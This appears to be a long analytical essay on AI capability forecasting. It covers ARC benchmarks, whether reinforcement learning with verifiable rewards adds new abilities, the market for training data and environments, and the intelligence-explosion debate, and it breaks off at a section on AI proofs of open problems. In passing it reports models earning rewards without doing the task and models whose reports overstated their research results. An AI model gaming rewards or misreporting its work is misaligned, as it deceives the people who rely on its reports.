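ARC puzzles let researchers study the same problem cheaply. Vakde spent 67 cents training a small model from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, and it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, CompressARC, starts untrained on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, and it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A model trained from scratch may still use a lot of data, because a team can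 generate as many practice puzzles as it likes. But Vakde's model and CompressARC show that better methods can replace a lot of data in a narrow subject, though nobody has shown the same for everything a language model learns.

### Better learners or wider coverage

The rules of the hidden games were not public, so Astra could not have succeeded by memorizing them from its training data. It had to discover each game's rules by playing. It is still disputed whether Astra could learn any unfamiliar task this way, or only a kind of task that its developers had prepared it for.

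The preparation would have been easy. ARC Prize has put 25 of the games online, and a developer could build thousands more like them, just as companies already build training tasks to order. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did so. The best score on the hidden games rose from 0.51% when they came out to 99.9% less than six months later, and a rise that fast fits this explanation.

The effect of the harness is evidence for the other explanation. OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, which would be odd if OpenAI had drilled the model on such games. Sol then nearly tripled its score on the public games without any change to its parameters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised its score to 95% with a harness that made it write a program of how each game works, test the program against what had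 already happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol could evidently learn these games, and the standard setup had hidden most of that ability.

Zeng and colleagues did supply the method, though, and could study the public games while designing it. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but not a harness made for the benchmark, because some of the intelligence in the result then comes from the people who wrote the harness. Astra's score is acceptable by that standard, so it is better evidence about the model.

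OpenAI also mentions that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is the right kind of test, but the game is a sequel, and Sol's training data probably included a great deal about the original.

It would be more convincing if a model whose training had already ended succeeded at a wholly new format on the day the format was released. Failure on that day would be harder to interpret. Chollet says he looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and that he will keep doing so until nobody can find any. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the tasks. In a fairer test, the designers would choose tasks without trying them on models first, and would let each model use its normal memory features.

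ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 already exist, so their scores at launch will show what they can do without practice. If they fail and their successors pass a few months later, the successors might be better learners or might have trained on similar tasks. Developers with open training data could distinguish these explanations by training two models, one with ARC-style puzzles and games in its data and one without, and testing both on a format unlike either the puzzles or the games. If the practice helped on that format too, it would have made the model a better learner, whereas if it helped only on ARC, it would just have prepared the model for similar tasks.

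## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Some people worry that training on human writing will hold models at about human level. The main reply is that in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts instead of human writing. Critics answer that those attempts still come from a model trained on human text, so RLVR may only make it more reliable at things it could already do.

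In Demski's account, training raises the ceiling on a model's abilities from human writing to human judgement, and then to automatic checks. In the 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski expected models to stay below the ceiling set by human judgement in practice, because the reward model learns that judgement imperfectly and the people giving the judgements often work in a hurry. Consistent with this, Demski found that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models made errors that were harder to spot. A program that checked every step would reject such proofs, although many of the checking programs used in RLVR test only the final answer.

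These ceilings limit what training can reward. A program may be able to verify a solution that no human could find, but the model has to produce that solution before training can reinforce it.

### The training loop

In each round of RLVR, the model writes a group of attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The updated model then writes the next group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a common formula for comparing an attempt with the average:

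$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. If three of eight attempts at the baker's problem are right, $A_i$ is 1.29 for each right attempt and −0.77 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its $A_i$ is 2.65, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

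If training samples attempts in groups of eight, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will succeed in about one group in 125. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that falls to one group in 125,000, and in practice training will never reward the solution. RLVR can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes finds. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a harder one until it starts to succeed there too. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

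### Why base models catch up

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, a model's pass@k, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$ and $k=256$, this is 92%. With $p=0.0001$, it is only 2.5%.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each exam problem on any one attempt. After RLVR, it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 1% to 70%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 92% to 70%.

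Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt, models trained by RLVR did much better than the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition problems held out from training:

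| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RLVR | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American competition, the trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. They concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. By contrast, training a base model on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised its score at every number of attempts, so the small models could learn more than they had through RLVR.

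Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' successes. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed problems and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was ambiguous, and they found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. Results were similar for programming, where it is much harder to get the right answer by guessing.

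One of the base model's solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two errors. The task is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, then writes 1,924 where the total should be 2,024 and 805 where another total should be 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73. The model evidently had a method for the problem but could not carry it out reliably, and RLVR is good at fixing that kind of weakness.

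### Why success over many attempts falls

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can make it less successful on other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

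The falling average concealed some gains. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence of gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Comparing eight failures gives no training signal, but an algorithm can also make failed attempts less probable, which leaves more probability for other approaches.

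Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to choices whose reasons are missing from the training data. In their simplest task, a model must find a route through a network, starting with a choice of branch. The training solutions show only the correct branch, not the search that found it. During training, the model became very confident in its first choice, whether right or wrong, and its success over many attempts rose and then fell. When the solutions ran backwards from the destination, there was no choice to make, and success stayed close to 100%.

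Most of these experiments trained models on worked solutions, but a check with RLVR produced the same pattern, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues also recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining, by making the model begin its attempts in different ways. This means at least some of the missing solutions were still in the model and had only become unlikely.

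*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) nevertheless argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so every base model literally "contains" every solution. The claim is testable only if the number of attempts is limited, and a fair test also needs problems that the base model almost never solves within that limit.

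### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a test from 25 simple operations on text, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One operation removes repeated letters and another reverses the text, so applying them in turn to "roll" gives "rol" and then "lor". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each operation separately. They then hid the definitions and used RLVR on problems that applied two operations in a row, rewarding the model only for the correct final text. The test problems used operations that had not appeared in the RLVR problems, and some applied more than two.

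RLVR on pairs of operations raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. RLVR on single operations left accuracy on these longer chains near zero. Training on the model's own correct solutions to the pairs, without reinforcement learning, never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%.

The results over many attempts also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. With more attempts, the base model caught up on single operations and pairs but fell further behind on longer chains. For chains of five, the RLVR model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, extra attempts should have narrowed the gap.

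The skill also carried over to a number puzzle, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). For a model that already knew the basics of the puzzle, RLVR on the text operations raised accuracy with three numbers from 17% to 35%. A model that had not learned those basics failed completely, even though it had the same practice combining operations.

Part of this gain may only have restored an ability that Llama had before the experiment. Before RLVR, the model ignored all but one of the operations in more than half of its answers. It had just been trained on about 116,000 single-operation examples, which may have taught it to expect only one operation. Giving the original Llama the definitions in its prompt and comparing it with the final model would help show how much of the ability is new.

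Similar training also helps on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RLVR on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains given hundreds of attempts.

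On the scale of coverage, a new chain of known operations is a new combination of covered parts. Producing one takes more than repeating a familiar procedure, but it does not require the model to form a new concept, the ability Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing.

### What earlier training has to supply

In most of these studies, researchers don't know what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) controlled every stage of training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models (100 million parameters) on machine-generated arithmetic word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses almost never counted.

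On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised success on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the practice problems. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised success within 128 attempts by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. If the practice problems were too easy or too hard, the gains on harder problems disappeared.

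Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides tested different parts of the range. Critics used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well, while their opponents used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. This explains some of the critics' results better than others. On one standard mathematics test, Yue and colleagues' base model already solved 96% of problems within 256 attempts, which left little room for improvement. On the competition problems in the table, it left 31% unsolved, and RLVR still didn't raise the total solved. Those problems may have been too far beyond the model's abilities, or practice on the others may have made it lose as many solutions as it gained.

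A further experiment tested how much the base model must know about a subject before RLVR can carry a skill over to it. The researchers wrote the same kinds of arithmetic problem about two settings, such as a zoo and a school. Pretraining covered the first setting thoroughly and the second only through very short problems. Half of the 200,000 RLVR problems then came from the second setting. When that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RLVR failed to carry the skill over. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting.

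This supports the critics on an important point, because even 100,000 practice problems could not make up for missing basics. It also shows that the basics can be far simpler than the skill that eventually grows from them. (One per cent is small only in relation to the rest. If it refers to tokens, it was about 100 million of the 10 billion in pretraining.)

Mid-training can supply what pretraining leaves out. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training worked best for problems slightly beyond those in pretraining, while spending most of it on RLVR worked best for much harder ones.

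Larger models can also benefit from a small amount of outside help. Cai and colleagues worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them before using RLVR. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models needed only a few added solutions, but those came from a teacher, so the result is weak evidence against the view that new abilities have to come from new data.

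### Longer training and a trillion parameters

Some researchers think earlier RLVR runs were too short. Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025 with a method called ProRL. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), they claimed that prolonged training can itself extend what a model can solve. Zhang and colleagues add that ProRL succeeded on synthetic reasoning tasks at which the base models were weak. Longer training alone can't explain the gains, since pass@256 fell as training continued in Yue and Chen's experiments. The choice of tasks probably mattered at least as much.

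Nearly all of these experiments used models far smaller than the best ones. In *Ring-Zero*, however, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, without giving it any human-written solutions. After the first stage of training, this model scored 84.2% on the 2026 American competition, and a related model with 104 billion parameters scored 65.3%. The larger model reached 92.5% after the researchers retrained its base on the shortest of its own correct solutions and applied more RLVR.

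Tang and colleagues report that the training had two phases. In the first, the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, and in the longer second phase it became more reliable on the problems it could by then solve. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model less than a hundredth of the size, which learned to solve new problems mostly in the early epochs. If this order is typical, researchers who compare a base model only with the model at the end of a long run will tend to miss the gains.

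The trillion-parameter model also began to check its own work and to try several approaches side by side, behaviors that Tang and colleagues describe as spontaneous. Whether RLVR created them depends on the pretraining data, which often includes reasoning written by other models, as Olmo's did. Yue and colleagues found that even a 7-billion-parameter base model sometimes went back and corrected itself.

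### When a rare success becomes a new ability

When the base model already solves the practice problems in a few attempts, RLVR mostly makes it more reliable at what it can already do. RLVR extends what the model can solve when the problems are slightly harder than the ones it usually solves, earlier training has taught it the basic skills, and the rewards depend on combining them. It does very little if the model lacks those skills or if none of its attempts succeed.

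The line between sharpening and extending is less clear for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves a five-step problem in 17% of attempts, so most groups of eight attempts contain a success that RLVR can reinforce. It solves a 40-step problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, too rarely for ordinary tests to detect. If practice on the short problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will solve the 40-step problem 13% of the time. Training has taught it no new kind of step, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

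Reliability also matters when the user can't recognise the right answer. A model that writes a working program once in a hundred attempts is useful if an automatic test can find that program, but a model that gives sound legal advice equally rarely is useless to a client who can't tell which advice is sound. Training that raises the rate to 95% gives the client something new, even if the base model could have produced the same advice.

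Such gains count fully in a forecast of how much work AI will do, because employers pay for tasks that a system completes dependably. Even if the base model set a strict limit, the models in these experiments were far below it. After 450 steps of RLVR, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28% of the competition problems on the first attempt, while its base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts. Developers could therefore more than double the first-attempt score without adding any new ability, and a better base model would raise the limit.

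## Whether supplying data for each missing skill could lead to AGI

RLVR depends on basic skills from earlier training and on practice problems of the right difficulty, and AI companies now pay for both. If a model is bad at building financial models in Excel, its developer can hire bankers to demonstrate the work and programmers to build a practice spreadsheet that checks the result automatically. The imaginary company that trains its model for one occupation after another is an exaggerated version of what AI companies already do. Forecasters can point out that this might automate most paid work, while critics reply that a system close to AGI wouldn't need so much training on specific tasks.

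### The market for made-to-order training data

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to judge models' answers and produce training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), said its network had more than five million experts and announced $750 million of investment at a valuation of $20 billion. Revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. In the first half of the year, about 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build AI models, and it paid its experts about two-thirds of its total revenue, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

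Mercor has several large competitors. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI labs spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for most of it.

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at firms that build environments. An environment is simulated software in which a model can practise, such as a copy of a shopping site. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Each practice task usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and one supplier estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing power.

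These sums are small compared with the total cost of computing power. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research in 2026. Spending on data could therefore grow several times larger before money became the main obstacle.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality. Models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by looking up the corrected code in a later version of the same project. A task also has to be difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. So developers have to keep buying harder tasks even for skills they have already covered.

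### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Better data may also explain much of the progress that forecasters extrapolate. They usually divide that progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever that growth doesn't explain. If an old method needs an amount $C$ of computing power to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs $C/f$, the algorithmic gain is $f$. In a newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that $f$ grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

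In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this gain comes from data. Companies have moved from training on uncurated web pages to using heavily processed and often machine-generated text, aimed at the skills they want models to have. Millidge's example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Epoch AI similarly compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

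Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, shows how much computing power the right data can save. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing power. However, the 3% doesn't include the computing power used to train the larger model, and some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

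Another explanation is that a few algorithms save more computing power as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks, and found that the Transformers' advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and all the smaller improvements included in the study contributed about 2.6 together. If this is right, measured efficiency can keep rising for years without any new invention, because companies train larger models.

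Gundlach and colleagues' study doesn't contradict Millidge's claim about tasks, although it seems to leave little for data to explain. They measured how well models predict text, not how well they do tasks, and they didn't compare datasets. Adding a few thousand problems like the baker's would hardly change a model's average error on web pages, yet it could raise the model's mathematics score a lot, as the Olmo team found in mid-training. The study also depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in its scaling experiments had 29 million parameters.

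Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, which is roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

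$$600 = 6\ (\text{cheaper hardware})\times 5\ (\text{algorithms})\times 2.5\ (\text{optimisation})\times 8\ (\text{data})$$

GPT-2 was trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on selected educational pages, which suit tests of knowledge. By Byrnes's estimates, data is the largest factor but accounts for slightly less than half of the software gain on a logarithmic scale. He chose them to fit the total and did not check them in detail, so they show only that Millidge's claim is plausible.

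Millidge proposed a direct test in which a 2022 design and a 2025 design are each trained separately on 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same computing power. Nobody seems to have done this at a large scale. The result would matter to forecasters because a better algorithm can help a model with everything it learns, while a new dataset helps mainly with what it covers. If data explains most of the recent gains, rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how models will do on tasks for which nobody has bought data.

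### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel turned the spending on data into an argument against short forecasts:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job, as people do, or they won't.
2. If they will, training them in advance to use Excel or a web browser is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI is not imminent.

Companies are paying for that training, so Patel infers that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

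Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem that a model could easily learn through training. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are valuable. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the biologist has many other small tasks, so building a training pipeline for each one wouldn't be worthwhile. A person can learn these tasks from a few explanations and some practice.

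The second step of the argument is weak. People who learn quickly at work still go to school first, and teaching a skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. The saving might be small once models can learn on the job, because one copy could learn a program and pass the skill to the others. But companies don't have such a model yet, and they need revenue in the meantime.

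A company that thinks it has an even chance of building a human-like learner within two years could still sensibly spend a billion dollars on practice tasks, if it expected the tasks to earn more than that before becoming obsolete. The spending is therefore good evidence that companies don't expect human-like learning within months, but it doesn't show that they expect to wait a decade.

The third step holds under Benson-Tilsen's definition of AGI, but it may fail under OpenAI's, because the imaginary company's model could meet that definition. Patel, whose own standard is the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, argues that no fixed set of skills could fully automate even one. A worker's tasks change from day to day, and many depend on what the worker has learned about their employer.

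A model can also learn from what it reads during a task without any change to its parameters, as GPT-6 Astra did in the games of ARC-AGI-3. This case falls between Patel's two alternatives. Such a model might identify macrophages after reading the laboratory's notes and looking at some labelled slides, but it would have to keep those notes and examples or learn the job again each time.

### Continual learning

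Researchers use "continual learning" to mean retaining and building on experience over months of work. Patel expected AI companies to release an early version in 2026 and thought that matching human ability might take another five to ten years. The precedent is learning from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, but models were still getting better at it years later.

Patel also describes Millidge's suggestion for how continual learning might work. Many copies of a model would do different jobs, then send what they had learned to a central model, which would combine the lessons. A skill that one copy learned could then spread to all of them, unlike a person's experience, which mostly stays with that person. This is one reason Patel thinks real AGI would be a much bigger change than people imagine. He expects it within a decade or two.

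If continual learning improves gradually, the dilemma is much weaker. For years, models would learn some things on the job and need training in advance for others, so companies would have good reason to invest in both.

### The long tail of tasks

How much work companies could automate by buying data for one task at a time depends on how unevenly work is spread across tasks. Suppose that all knowledge work consists of a million kinds of task, and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common kind then occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of all occurrences that belongs to the $n$ most common kinds is

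$$\text{share}(n)=\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx\frac{\ln n+0.58}{14.39}$$

Suppose also that a model needs 500 practice problems for each kind of task. If each problem costs $1,000, plus $2,400 for the computing power to train on it, each kind of task costs $1.7 million. All these assumptions are illustrative, although the prices are within the range that Barber and Denain report.

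| Kinds of task covered | Share of occurrences | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | $1.7 billion |
| 10,000 | 68% | $17 billion |
| 100,000 | 84% | $170 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | $1.7 trillion |

Covering each further 16% of the work multiplies the total cost by ten, but much of that work might still be worth the cost. Patel puts the pay of all knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the total is $20 trillion and every occurrence of a task is worth the same, the 100,000th kind of task accounts for about $14 million of pay a year. A company that earned a tenth of that would recover the $1.7 million it spent in a little over a year. For the millionth kind, it would take about 12 years.

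Covering 84% of the work would not automate 84% of jobs. If a person does a hundred things a day, the model could do about 84 of them, but someone would still have to do the rest. Employers might then give one person the remaining work from six jobs. That would be an enormous economic change, but it would not meet Patel's definition of AGI.

The result depends heavily on how many kinds of task there are. If every laboratory's slides count as a separate kind, there may be far more than a million. With a billion kinds, the 100,000 most common would make up only 57% of occurrences. The rare ones would also serve few customers, so they would be harder to pay for. Foody likewise says that an agent needs to know both how people do a task and how a particular company does it, and that no model starts with either. Mercor has a commercial reason to say so, since it sells the remedy. But 茄子 reports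 that Mercor also expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028, so it is betting that training models for individual companies can be profitable.

Generalisation would make the project much cheaper. If training on one kind of task also taught the model nine similar ones, the cost would fall tenfold. The evidence that skills transfer this way is mixed. RLVR can carry a skill into a new setting when the model already knows the basics, but one founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. AI might also reduce the cost by building the environments. So far this has often worked badly, and a researcher at one lab complained that everyone uses AI to copy websites and the copies are too buggy to be useful.

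### Automating AI research first

Companies might not need to supply data for every rare skill if they can automate AI research. They would collect data for that work, and the automated researchers would find a way to learn everything else from much less data. Demski took this argument from *AI 2027*. It requires only that models with basic limitations can speed up research enough to find what they lack.

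Patel finds it very implausible that a researcher lacking learning abilities every child has could discover how to build general intelligence, which people have been trying to do for the better part of a century. Patel compares the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume.

However, a researcher can discover an ability without having it. Evolution produced human learning without being able to learn as people do, although it needed a vast search. Patel's objection is stronger if the research itself requires that kind of learning. Researchers at the frontier have to draw conclusions from a few experiments on methods nobody has written about, and a model that needs a lot of data should be weakest there.

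Patel also argues that companies' behaviour reveals what they expect, since automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. But selling a model that makes good slides could help pay for the research, so this is weak evidence of their expectations.

Experiments in 2026 tested parts of AI research separately. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are much weaker evidence that they can invent one.

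Models did far better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

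Toby Ord had listed choosing experiments and inventing new designs among the parts of research that models might lack. By late 2026, models were very good at choosing experiments, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success, but the evidence that they could invent new designs was weak. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the contrast.

METR's November assessment that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic is more relevant than either test because it is about actual research. But it measures people and AI working together. Faster coding and better-chosen experiments could produce such a speed-up even if people still supplied all the important new ideas. The assessment therefore supports Demski's claim that limited models can accelerate research, but does not show whether those models will find what they lack.

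### Data shortages and an intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the same route in three phases. In the first, AI becomes as good as people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves the software it runs on, which makes it better at research and lets it improve the software even faster. In the third, AI learns the many other jobs in the economy.

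Forethought thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay the first phase. Programming data is abundant, but data that shows good judgement about what to research is much scarcer. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of an AI researcher's work. Patel's objection is mainly about this phase, and Forethought does not claim to have answered it.

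Forethought expects data to cause two further problems during the explosion. The first is that AI will have learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples. No such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented, so it may use the new method less well than the old one. AI could write its own examples, but that takes time and computing power. The second problem is improving the quality of the data. Companies can now do this by paying better experts, but once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to produce better work than anyone has done before.

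Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. This assumes the slowdown stays about the same for each improvement. If instead the first took no longer, the second took twice as long and the third took four times as long, all three would take 12 months. Forethought expects the slowdown to be fairly minor and would be surprised if it more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

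Computing power may be a more serious obstacle. The standard model of an explosion assumes that doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$, and that progress accelerates if $r$ is greater than 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the past gain came from training larger models, research alone achieved less than it seemed to, and $r$ is lower than estimated. Forethought accepts that this could prevent an explosion. Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely for the same reason, but adds that the problem may be smaller if better data drove the progress. Automated researchers might then speed up progress by building better practice environments.

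For the third phase, Forethought relies on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. Similarly, a method that AI researchers developed on software tasks might also work for accounting or nursing, even if the model they first trained with it could do neither. This is a good reply to critics who infer from models' narrow skills that no new learning method could spread across the economy, but it applies only once someone has found a method that needs as little data as people do.

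The new system would still need some examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, because their private knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them, and thinks competition would pressure the rest. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, but companies could hold out longer where competition is weak.

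## What AI proofs of open mathematical problems show

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had proved it before, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data. The same is true of the hundreds of other open problems that AI systems solved in 2026. These results are therefore the hardest test of the view that what models can do is explained by what their training data covered.

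### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that the number of primes up to $n$ is close to what it would be if each whole number $x$ were prime with probability $1/\ln x$, with an error never much larger than $\sqrt n$. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498. The error is about 130, well under $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000. In its original form, from 1859, the hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line.

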